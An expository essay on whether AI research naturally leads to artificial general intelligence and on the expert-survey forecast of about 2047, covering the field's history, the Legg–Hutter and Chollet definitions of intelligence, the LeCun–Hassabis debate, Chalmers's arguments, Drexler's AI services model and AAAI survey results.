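# Whether Building Intelligent Machines Leads to Artificial General Intelligence, and the Mid-Century Forecast

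## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do the range of intellectual work that humans do, at or above a stated human level. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, a system built for and competent at one task, such as playing chess, or a small family of tasks. People who write about AGI often claim both that AI research naturally leads to it and that experts expect it around the middle of this century.

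The first claim rests on the idea that human intelligence is general, in that the same person can learn algebra and plan a wedding, so anyone who keeps succeeding at building intelligent machines should end up with a general one. The weaker reading of the claim is the historical claim that AI researchers are trying to build AGI. The stronger reading is that their work will produce AGI even if most of them are trying to build something else, because progress on narrow systems eventually yields a general one.

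The second claim is about expert opinion and rests mainly on surveys in which AI researchers give the probability that machines will reach some level of ability by some year. The most quoted figure, 2047, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a 2023 survey. A claim of this kind can go wrong if the experts do not hold the view that the headline figure suggests, or if they hold it but are mistaken.

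The two claims are independent. AI research could lead to AGI in 2030 or in 2150. AGI could also arrive in 2050 by another route, for example if AI research stalled but neuroscientists learned to copy the workings of a human brain. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, held the first claim without the second. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) answered the question of whether we will ever reach human-level AI with "Sure", and the question of when with "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on AI since its early decades, took much the same position. In a history of the field, Nilsson (2010) predicted that human-made artifacts would "someday" equal and exceed human intelligence, but gave no year. He reasoned that humans are themselves machines and that people will have economic as well as scientific reasons to build others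 as capable.

AI systems in late 2026 can do many things, especially in mathematics and software, that only a few years ago researchers thought were decades away. Both claims need to be tested again because much of the argument over them dates from when machines could do far less.

### What AI researchers set out to build

The computer was a general-purpose device from the start. The British mathematician Alan Turing had shown that one machine, given the right program, can do the work of any other computing machine, so engineers need not build a new one for each job. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) showed students the passage in which Turing wrote that "a single one will suffice". The hardware is general in the sense that a computer with enough memory and time can run a program for general intelligence, if one exists, but Turing's result does not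 imply that anyone will manage to write that program.

McCarthy's *From Here to Human-Level AI* traces the first scientific discussion of human-level machine intelligence to a 1947 lecture by Turing. Turing's 1950 paper then made the idea a goal by proposing the test that now bears his name. As Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes it, a judge exchanges text with an unseen human and an unseen machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. The judge may raise any subject, so a program that knew only chess would fail quickly. Breadth was therefore part of the goal, though McCarthy remarked that the 1950 paper did not explain how to reach that goal.

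Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a research programme under the name "artificial intelligence". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, they asked for support for ten people to spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They started from the conjecture that learning, like every other "feature of intelligence", can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought the main obstacle was a lack of good programs, not computing power.

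The Dartmouth conjecture, which people often cite as the founding statement of the first claim, points toward that claim but is more limited. It concerns what is possible "in principle" and gives no date. It also treats each feature of intelligence separately, so a hundred machines that each simulated one feature would confirm it, even though none of them would be an AGI. The four proposers promised only a significant advance on "one or more" of their problems in a summer.

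Early work did nonetheless aim at generality. McCarthy credited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon with making the first start, in 1954, on programming a computer for general intelligence. Their General Problem Solver treated any problem as the task of turning one expression into another by a fixed set of permitted steps. McCarthy thought this was too limited a view of what intelligence requires, but its aim was still general. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) judged that most researchers who entered the field in its first sixty years were drawn by the goal of human-level intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the field a little more cautiously, as devoted to building artificial animals and, "for many", artificial persons.

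### The turn to specialised systems

The work people did in AI became different from what had drawn them to the field. McCarthy dated the change to the 1970s, when AI appeared as an industrial technology with limited goals. Nilsson's *Eye on the Prize* (1995) described a major shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which were highly competent within one area of expertise and useless outside it.

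Part of the reason was money. When Nilsson proposed work on general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors would ask, "Just exactly what is your robot going to do?", and were seldom satisfied to hear that it was supposed to be general-purpose. Reputation also mattered. In a passage that Ciro Santilli quotes on a personal website, Nilsson recalled colleagues who did not want to risk the field's new respectability, and blamed this "conservatism" for a drift from "strong AI", the attempt to mechanise human-level intelligence, towards "weak AI", the building of aids to human thought. The field's tools were also good enough to be useful on other problems. In *Routes to the Summit*, a talk abstract from about fifty years into AI research, Nilsson compared human-level AI to an unclimbed peak, and many researchers to climbers who had taken their excellent equipment down into "green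 valleys" to work on problems in biology, business and defence. Nilsson added that those who stayed on the mountain might need another fifty years or longer.

In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy wrote that the demand to exploit existing results had led many people to "mistakenly redefine AI" so that humans kept the parts of a task that a human-level program ought to do itself. In *The Logical Road to Human Level AI*, McCarthy (2005) still named human-level AI as the eventual goal of the research, but conceded that most research at the time had much more limited aims.

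McCarthy also had a precise idea of what the limited systems lacked. Most AI programs, like most scientific theories, work in what McCarthy called a bounded informatic situation, meaning that a person decides beforehand which facts can matter. McCarthy's counterexample was an exam question that asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The examiner wants the student to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom, but a student might instead drop the barometer from the roof and time the fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. To grade these replies, an examiner needs knowledge of gravity, sunlight and janitors that nobody could have fully listed in advance. A general system has to work out for itself which facts are relevant, whereas a narrow one relies on its designer's choice.

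This history only partly supports the weaker reading of the first claim. The founders aimed for general intelligence, and a minority never gave up that aim, but for some decades most of the field worked on other things. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) still treated AGI as a specialised area within AI, and contrasted it with the larger body of work on tasks like playing Go or interpreting mammograms. The aim has since regained favour, at least among companies such as OpenAI, which present AGI as the ultimate goal of AI research.

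McCarthy and Nilsson disagreed about the stronger reading. McCarthy doubted that much of the research aimed at short-term results was on any path to human-level AI, and said the people doing it did not claim that it was. Nilsson was more hopeful, and in 1995 expected a new generation of general programs that would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. Neither man was neutral. McCarthy in particular had spent nearly fifty years on a rival approach, which represents common-sense knowledge in mathematical logic, and in his 2004 slides he also denied that bigger neural networks would be enough. Much larger neural networks have since become the basis of the leading systems.

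### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on arms races by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, and is unrelated to this dispute. Gubrud meant machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military job, from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could do such work.

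Few people noticed, and the term entered general use by a second route, which Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* describes. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel preferred this to "strong AI" because calling other systems "weak" seemed a needless insult to the builders of a system like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines really have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

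The new name implied criticism of other researchers' work. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as an attempt to return to the field's original goal by people who thought their colleagues were spending too much effort on single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that split researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. She also points out that many of the supposedly lesser goals, including game-playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence. This is some evidence for the stronger reading of the first claim.

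Goertzel and Pennachin's definition emphasized learning. *Artificial general intelligence or AGI a very short history* (2024) quotes their requirement that systems solve complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve new ones that they "didn't know about at the time of their creation". This standard differs from Gubrud's, since a machine might learn new things readily and still be a poor replacement for a mine manager. Goertzel also concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, so "general" has to mean general enough by some measure that the word does not specify.

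Both early uses included a forecast. Gubrud thought AGI possible within the first few decades of the twenty-first century, and Goertzel and Pennachin wrote of engineering it "in the short term". This may be partly why claims about where AI research leads and when it will get there have been made together ever since.

### What the surveys ask about

The surveys behind the mid-century date mostly do not ask about AGI. They ask about two other things, which sound alike.

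The first is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second is full automation of labour (FAOL), which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* defines as the point "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A job that machines could do therefore counts as automatable even if employers still give it to people.

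Both HLMI and FAOL are harder to reach than AGI as defined above. "Every task", on a plain reading, includes physical work, and the occupations that respondents considered just before the FAOL question included truck driver and surgeon. Cost also matters. A machine that did all the intellectual work of a good lawyer at ten times the lawyer's fee might qualify as an AGI but would not qualify as HLMI. A forecast for HLMI is therefore only indirect evidence about AGI, and if anything it should give a later date. Respondents in 2023 put FAOL about seventy years after HLMI, although the two should be close together, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

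### What a median date is

The public usually sees the answers to such questions as a median date, the year by which a forecaster, or a group's combined forecast, gives a 50% chance that an event will have happened. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2047 and a 70% chance by 2080, and thinks there is a 15% chance that it never comes. The researcher's median date is 2047, which leaves a 50% chance that HLMI comes later or never: 20% between 2047 and 2080, 15% after 2080, and 15% never.

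A colleague might be sure that HLMI will come between 2042 and 2052 and think every moment in that decade equally likely. The colleague's median date would also be 2047, but the two would disagree about nearly everything else, including whether there is a real chance of HLMI by 2030, which the colleague rules out.

If F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by year t, the median date is the first year in which F(t) reaches 0.5. Someone who gives "never" a probability above 0.5 has no median date. An average date would be a worse measure, because any nonzero probability of "never" makes the average infinite.

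To find a group's median date, the survey's analysts combine the respondents' curves into a single aggregate forecast and take the year in which it crosses 50%. The 2047 figure is such a date. It does not mean that half of the researchers expect HLMI by 2047, and a group's median date can be one that hardly any of its members would give.

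## The argument that building intelligence leads to general intelligence

People who claim that AI research naturally leads to AGI seldom write out the steps. One way to reconstruct them is:

1. AI researchers are trying to build intelligent machines.
2. Intelligence in the full sense is general.
3. Nothing in nature prevents a machine from being intelligent in that sense.
4. Researchers will keep trying.
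5. So they will eventually build AGI.

The conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone. People can spend centuries trying to do something possible and still fail, so the argument also needs the assumption that people who pursue a possible goal for long enough will reach it. The argument depends mostly on that unstated assumption and on premise 2. Premise 3 is well supported, and premise 1 is roughly true, at least of the field's founders and of companies such as OpenAI.

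### Two senses of "intelligent"

The argument works only if "intelligent" means the same thing in premise 1 as in premise 2. In everyday use, a machine counts as intelligent if it does something well that people need intelligence to do. The builders of the chess computer Deep Blue were trying to make an intelligent machine in this sense, and nearly everyone else in the field is trying to do the same. But intelligence in this sense need not be general, since Deep Blue could only play chess.

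If instead only a general system counts as intelligent, premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 1 becomes the much stronger claim that researchers are trying to build general systems. For several decades, that was true only of a minority. Someone who reads "intelligent" in the everyday sense in premise 1 and in the full sense in premise 2 will conclude that chess programmers were on their way to AGI, but only because the word changed meaning between the premises.

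### The Legg–Hutter measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the best-known attempt to make the full sense exact. Shane Legg had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" a few years earlier. He and Marcus Hutter collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this definition into a formula.

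An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern. An agent's score is

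Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its "universal intelligence".
- μ is a single environment.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The behaviour may include chance, as with the coins.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, which lies between 0 and 1.
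- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed general-purpose computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that μ gets in the total. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

Simple environments count for more partly because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. The other reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but its fifth value is 58. On intelligence tests, 10 is the correct answer, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that rewards agents for the same preference for simplicity.

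Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which add up to 0.875.

| Agent | Score in each environment | Calculation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist in the simplest environment | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| Good generalist | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.875 × 0.7 | 0.61 |
| Mediocre generalist | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.875 × 0.5 | 0.44 |
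| Specialist in the most complex environment | 0, 0, 1 | 0.125 × 1 | 0.125 |

The measure can rank a specialist above a generalist. An agent that does equally well in every environment needs a score of about 0.57 in each to match the specialist in the simplest one, but only about 0.14 to match the specialist in the most complex one. Deep Blue specialized in a complex environment. The rules of chess take many bits to describe, so chess has a tiny weight in the full sum, and Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue's universal intelligence would be very low.

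They rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program. This program keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time, and otherwise acts at random. It can learn simple regularities in almost any environment, which Deep Blue cannot, but it could not do the job of a lawyer or a mine manager. A program can therefore be general and still be far from an AGI, which must also reach a human level.

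On this measure, making a machine more intelligent is close to making it more general. Someone who uses this measure to argue that AI research must lead to generality because it aims at intelligence is partly repeating the definition. The definition does not settle whether any research will produce a machine with a high score.

How much generality a high score requires also depends on the reference machine, which determines which environments count as simple. The mathematics does not determine which machine to use, so someone has to choose. Legg and Hutter point out that switching to another machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for "reasonable" machines. But the weights depend on K exponentially, so ten extra bits divide a weight by 1,024. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the right choice of machine can make an agent's score depend almost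 entirely on any chosen environment. If chess had a weight of 0.5 and all other environments together had a weight of 0.001, a perfect chess player that could do nothing else would score 0.5 out of a possible 0.501.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly on any reference machine either, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition, not a practical test. They do not know how well a human would do, but they suspect that the human score may not be high compared with that of some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

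### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet separates intelligence from breadth of skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for the system's initial knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from that experience to the tasks. Skill is only the output of intelligence. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new board game, one after fifty games and the other after five million, the first is far more intelligent. Chollet worries that a developer who can supply unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice can produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system that hardly generalises.

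A critic might object that a machine could pass any test of behaviour by looking up its replies in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter answer that they "simply do not care" whether an agent is efficient, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Such a table would score very high under their formula but close to zero under Chollet's definition.

Premise 2 is not true by definition on Chollet's account, because the scope of tasks can be wide or narrow. A program that could learn any new board game in an afternoon, but nothing else, would be highly intelligent over that scope without being general. Conversely, a company might add skills to a system one at a time, with a vast amount of training for each, until the system could do most human intellectual work. The system would then be close to AGI but have little intelligence in Chollet's sense. It would probably not reach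 AGI, because some human intellectual work involves problems that nobody has met before, for which no training data exist.

Chollet's definition may leave something out. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who formerly led AI research at Meta, has a view similar to Chollet's. He thinks people show real intelligence when they solve a new problem without prior training, and therefore suggests that current language models are not intelligent, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

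### Whether general intelligence exists

Premise 2 can also be read as a factual claim, based on the apparent generality of human intelligence. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems call for different abilities, some of which interfere with each other. Young children learn fast and flexibly because their minds are changing quickly, but this also makes them poor long-term planners. Gopnik expects machines to face similar trade-offs.

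People who do well on one type of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a single underlying factor, called g. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan, among others, disputes this explanation. He argues that such tests capture what a culture currently values and teaches. Schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which were out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but Lupyan sees no reason to think the children are more intelligent.

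Even if g is real, it describes differences between people. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) notes in *The Singularity* that abilities which go together in humans need not go together in artificial systems. For example, a person who could beat the world chess champion would probably be quick to learn many other things, but Deep Blue could not learn any of them, even though it beat him.

LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued about the same question in public in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both sides. LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." He said humans are bad at chess because they lack the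 memory to search the tree of possible moves. LeCun had long held this view. In an earlier talk at Columbia University, reported by Columbia Engineering, he said that he hated the term AGI, and that the only problems people can think of are the ones that people can think of.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it meets. In his view, a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". He thinks human brains and AI foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, meet this standard because both are approximately Turing machines, able in principle to carry out any computation. He also found it amazing that brains which evolved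 for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with the rest of civilisation "from science to 747s".

Two months later LeCun and three co-authors published a fuller answer, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, and add that even if it is, limits on memory, time and attention leave it able to handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They also accuse their opponents of circular reasoning for defining generality as what humans can do and then holding up humans as the model of generality. Magnus Carlsen, they say, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. Some animals can also do things that humans cannot do well, such as navigating by echoes.

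I find neither side's main argument convincing as it stands. A cheap laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, and nobody thinks this makes it intelligent. Hassabis's claim is about learning, which is more than running a program somebody else has written. Turing's result is only about running programs, so it does not show that a brain or a foundation model could learn anything computable for itself.

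LeCun's argument depends on how one counts problems. A rule that takes ten yes-or-no inputs and returns one yes-or-no answer has to cover 1,024 combinations of inputs, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules, or about 10^308. No brain could learn more than a tiny fraction of them, so any finite learner looks narrow if every rule counts equally. But almost all of these rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn, and they hardly matter under a measure that gives simple rules more weight, such as the Legg–Hutter measure.

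The force of the "no free lunch" theorem depends on the same choice. Roughly, the theorem is that no learning method beats the others on average over all possible problems, and Goldfeder and colleagues use it against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. Legg and Hutter had already replied that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their measure does not use. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads finite resources over infinitely many tasks will have almost nothing for each. A system can avoid this by concentrating on the tasks that matter most, but that is the partial specialisation Hassabis had conceded.

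The disagreement matters less for AGI than its tone suggests, because AGI needs only the range of intellectual work that humans do, even if that range is narrow by some absolute standard. LeCun believes machines can reach human-level intelligence. In place of AGI, he and his co-authors propose building a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. Such a system could learn to do everything an AGI does. They would prefer to build many specialists, mainly because they expect specialists to perform better for the same resources.

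Doubts about whether general intelligence exists are a bigger problem for the idea that work on narrow systems will eventually produce a general one. If human intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, success with one gives less reason to expect success with the next. Chalmers shows how to restate a related argument, about machines that design better machines, in terms of particular abilities such as programming, without assuming that there is such a thing as intelligence. A weaker argument for AGI could be made in the same way, but it would need evidence that each ability is within reach, or that the abilities also occur together in machines.

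### Whether a machine could have it

Chalmers gives two arguments that machines can match human intelligence. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and he judges intelligence by behaviour alone.

The first starts from the possibility of emulating a brain, that is, of simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. It has three premises:

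- The human brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
- People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI before long, "absent defeaters", a qualification discussed below.

Several philosophers and scientists deny one premise or another. The mathematician Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer, and that if brains can exploit such processes, engineers may be able to build something that does too. John Searle objects that even a perfect emulation might not understand anything. Chalmers sets this aside because a system that behaved as if it were intelligent would transform the world whether or not it understood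 anything. He takes more seriously the possibility that a nonphysical mind influences the brain in ways that nobody can copy. He sees little evidence for this, but does not regard the question as settled.

I think the second premise is the weakest. Chalmers supports it partly by saying that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes, but that being possible in principle does not show that anyone will be able to scan a brain in enough detail or afford the computing power. He also appeals to the general progress of science, which is reasonable but much less certain. Even a successful emulation would depend heavily on neuroscience, so it would show that human-level machines are possible without showing that ordinary AI research leads to them.

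The second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers says one could object that evolution might have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat. He suggests adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to the premise that evolution produced intelligence, so that anyone who believes in extraordinary luck or divine help has to reject that premise openly.

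We cannot easily rule out that human intelligence evolved by luck, because we can infer little about the odds from our own existence. Only intelligent creatures can ask how likely intelligence was to evolve, and they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, even if it failed to evolve on a billion others. But premise 3 requires only that ordinary matter can be arranged to think at a human level, and our existence does show that.

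### From aim to result

The remaining assumption is that people who try for long enough to do something possible will succeed. This kind of confidence often rests on a mistake that the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named the first-step fallacy in the 1960s. People commit it when they treat an early success as a step towards the final goal, without any reason to think that more steps of the same kind will get them there. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI for several decades, compared it to climbing a hill and concluding that you will reach the sky if you keep going. He also argued that there was no reason to think AI was possible at all, in which case it made no sense to speak of progress towards it.

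The brain shows that the goal can be met, which I think answers Dreyfus's further claim but not the original objection. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn other metals into gold. This is possible, and physicists did it in the twentieth century, but they used nuclear reactions that no alchemist's furnace could have produced. The alchemists' method could never have worked, even though they were persistent and some of them made real discoveries in chemistry along the way.

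The fallacy was a stronger objection to the argument when AI had few successes. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. He thought the long series of failed predictions should make people revise their views significantly. Since then, large neural networks have succeeded at tasks as different as conversation, programming and proving theorems. This is better evidence that the current path leads toward general intelligence than one impressive chess program was, but it cannot show that the same methods will work for the tasks AI still can't do.

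Chalmers assumes in a footnote that someone who has the capacity to do a thing, is sufficiently motivated and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. He calls the cases where motivation or circumstances fail "defeaters", and mentions disasters, disinclination and active prevention. For instance, a nuclear war might destroy the necessary technology, or people might decide that the research is too dangerous and stop it. Premise 4 is in effect the claim that no defeater will occur, or at least that none will be permanent. Chalmers recognises that nothing about AI itself can guarantee this. Researchers might also lose interest in AGI because narrow systems pay better.

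Chalmers does not count everything that could stop AI as a defeater, because his conclusion would then mean only that AI will come unless something stops it. If people are unable to build AI, his conclusion is false. This makes the assumption about motivated people plausible, but his conclusion then depends more on the claim that people will have the capacity, which is the weakest part of both of his arguments. The line between a defeater and a lack of capacity is also unclear. For example, AGI might need more computing power than anyone could ever afford. Chalmers allows that a shortage of resources might count either as an unfavourable circumstance, which would leave his conclusion intact, or as a lack of capacity, which would refute it.

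Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by about 2040, but gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

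## Arguments that machine intelligence will stay specialised or fall short

People who doubt that AI research will lead to AGI disagree about what would stop it. Some expect collections of specialised systems to do the work first, leaving little reason to build a general one. Others say AGI is a bad goal, or one that most researchers do not share. The most radical critics argue nobody can build AGI, at least not by training machines on data.

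### Bounded services in place of a general agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from the services that AI developers supply, whereas other writers have often pictured advanced AI as a single artificial mind that pursues its own goals. An AI service delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time", according to *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong. A translation service, for example, takes a document, returns it in another language and stops. Drexler thinks people can do without agents that pursue open-ended goals for as long as they run.

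Any fixed set of services would leave gaps as soon as someone needed something new. Drexler's solution is to have AI develop new services too, since that work also consists of tasks that AI can automate, such as choosing a design, training a system and testing it. Suppose a shipping firm wants to check customs forms in a language that no existing product handles. It would give the job to a development service, which would build and test a suitable checker. As development services improved, the range of available services would grow until it covered nearly every task people wanted done. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". The system as a whole would be general because it could always add another ability, even if each part had only a few.

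Drexler gives a similar account of how AI could speed up its own progress. If services did more and more of the work of AI research, AI would improve faster and faster without any machine having to rewrite itself. He concludes that general agents "offer no compelling value", since customers pay to have tasks done and services could do them. He does not claim that AGI is impossible, and he warns that advanced services could make it easier for someone to build a dangerous general agent.

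The main reply is that developers have found it cheaper to start with a general model than to train a separate system from scratch for each task in the economy, which is what many people took Drexler to be describing. Foundation models are very expensive to train initially, but adapting one to a new use takes only a little extra training or just written instructions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a specialised system costs $1 million to train, a general model costs $100 million, and adapting the general model to one task costs $10,000. The general model is then cheaper for covering more than 101 tasks, and an economy has many thousands.

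Scarce data also favours general models. Few people have written about checking customs forms in a minor language, so a system trained only on that task would have little to learn from. A general model can draw on what it has learned about customs, forms and the language from other sources. Drexler observed that extensive knowledge of the world can improve translation, but he thought a system could have such knowledge and still focus narrowly on the task. That is true, but a developer who has paid for a model with that much knowledge has a strong incentive to sell it for other tasks too.

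Drexler's account still describes much of how people use these models. A company that asks a general model to fix a software fault usually sets a budget and expects the work to end when the fault is gone, so the service is bounded even though the model is general. Specialised systems also keep an advantage when a task is so common that a small, cheap system for it pays for itself. Goldfeder and colleagues, who would rather build many specialists than one generalist, may be right about such tasks.

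Drexler's argument is mainly about agents, and it does little to show that machine intelligence will stay narrow. His subtitle describes comprehensive services "as General Intelligence". Whether they would amount to an AGI depends on whether the whole collection counts as one machine. The surveys behind the mid-century date avoid this problem because respondents estimated when "unaided machines" could do every task, and a large enough collection of services would qualify. Drexler's model even offers some support for the stronger reading of the first claim, that work on narrow systems will end in general ability. In his account, generality results from automating one task after another, including the task of automating tasks, so nobody needs to aim at it.

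### Whether AGI is the goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. One is an illusion of consensus, since people who say they are working towards AGI often mean different things by it. Another is bad science, which is more common when researchers measure progress towards something they have not defined. A third, "generality debt", builds up when people put off deciding what a system is for and who should benefit from it, because they assume a general system will be good for everything.

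The other three traps concern how a goal comes to dominate. Researchers may treat a choice that involves political and moral values as purely technical. A goal may win because of money or luck rather than merit, which the paper calls the "goal lottery". And the people who set the goal may leave out other disciplines and the communities that AI affects. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to include more people in choosing them. If the field needs a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings".

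The objection about definitions is strong, and it also affects forecasts, because two people who predict AGI for 2040 may be predicting different events. But a vague goal can still be useful. A researcher who shares McCarthy and Nilsson's worry about over-specialised work might keep AGI as a distant aim while using much more precise goals from year to year.

Researchers may also pursue AGI whether or not they should. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, complains that companies constantly present AGI as imminent and that this tilts public debates about AI in their favour. Fortune (2025) reported that company leaders' predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy. If these critics are right about the goal's influence, the companies best able to build AGI are trying to do so, regardless of what the rest of the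 field would prefer.

The best-known evidence about what the rest of the field would prefer comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society. For a report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) assembled a panel of 24 experienced researchers and surveyed its wider community, receiving 475 responses. About 20% of respondents were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America.

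In the survey, 77% of respondents gave priority to designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% to "the direct pursuit of AGI", according to a short note on the results by the researcher Teun van der Weij. This suggests that most respondents do not put AGI ahead of everything else, but not that 77% oppose it. Someone who wants to build AGI can also want it to have an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and would probably choose the first option. The survey report's summary, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, describes a "cautious yet forward-moving approach" and a preference for responsible development over a race.

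Francesca Rossi, the computer scientist who led the panel, was wary of the term AGI. "Different people mean different things when they talk about AGI," she told Brodsky in *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, where Rossi works. She added that if AGI means replacing people, the aim should instead be AI that augments human intelligence.

### Whether current methods will scale

In another AAAI survey result, which drew more attention, 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Scaling up means using bigger models, more data and more computing power without changing the basic method.

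News reports gave the 76% figure as a share of all 475 respondents, but it may describe a smaller group, because respondents could choose which themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, the study of machines that learn by acting in the physical world. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% would be a share of about 150 to 260 people. Those who chose a theme may also have had stronger views on it than those who did not.

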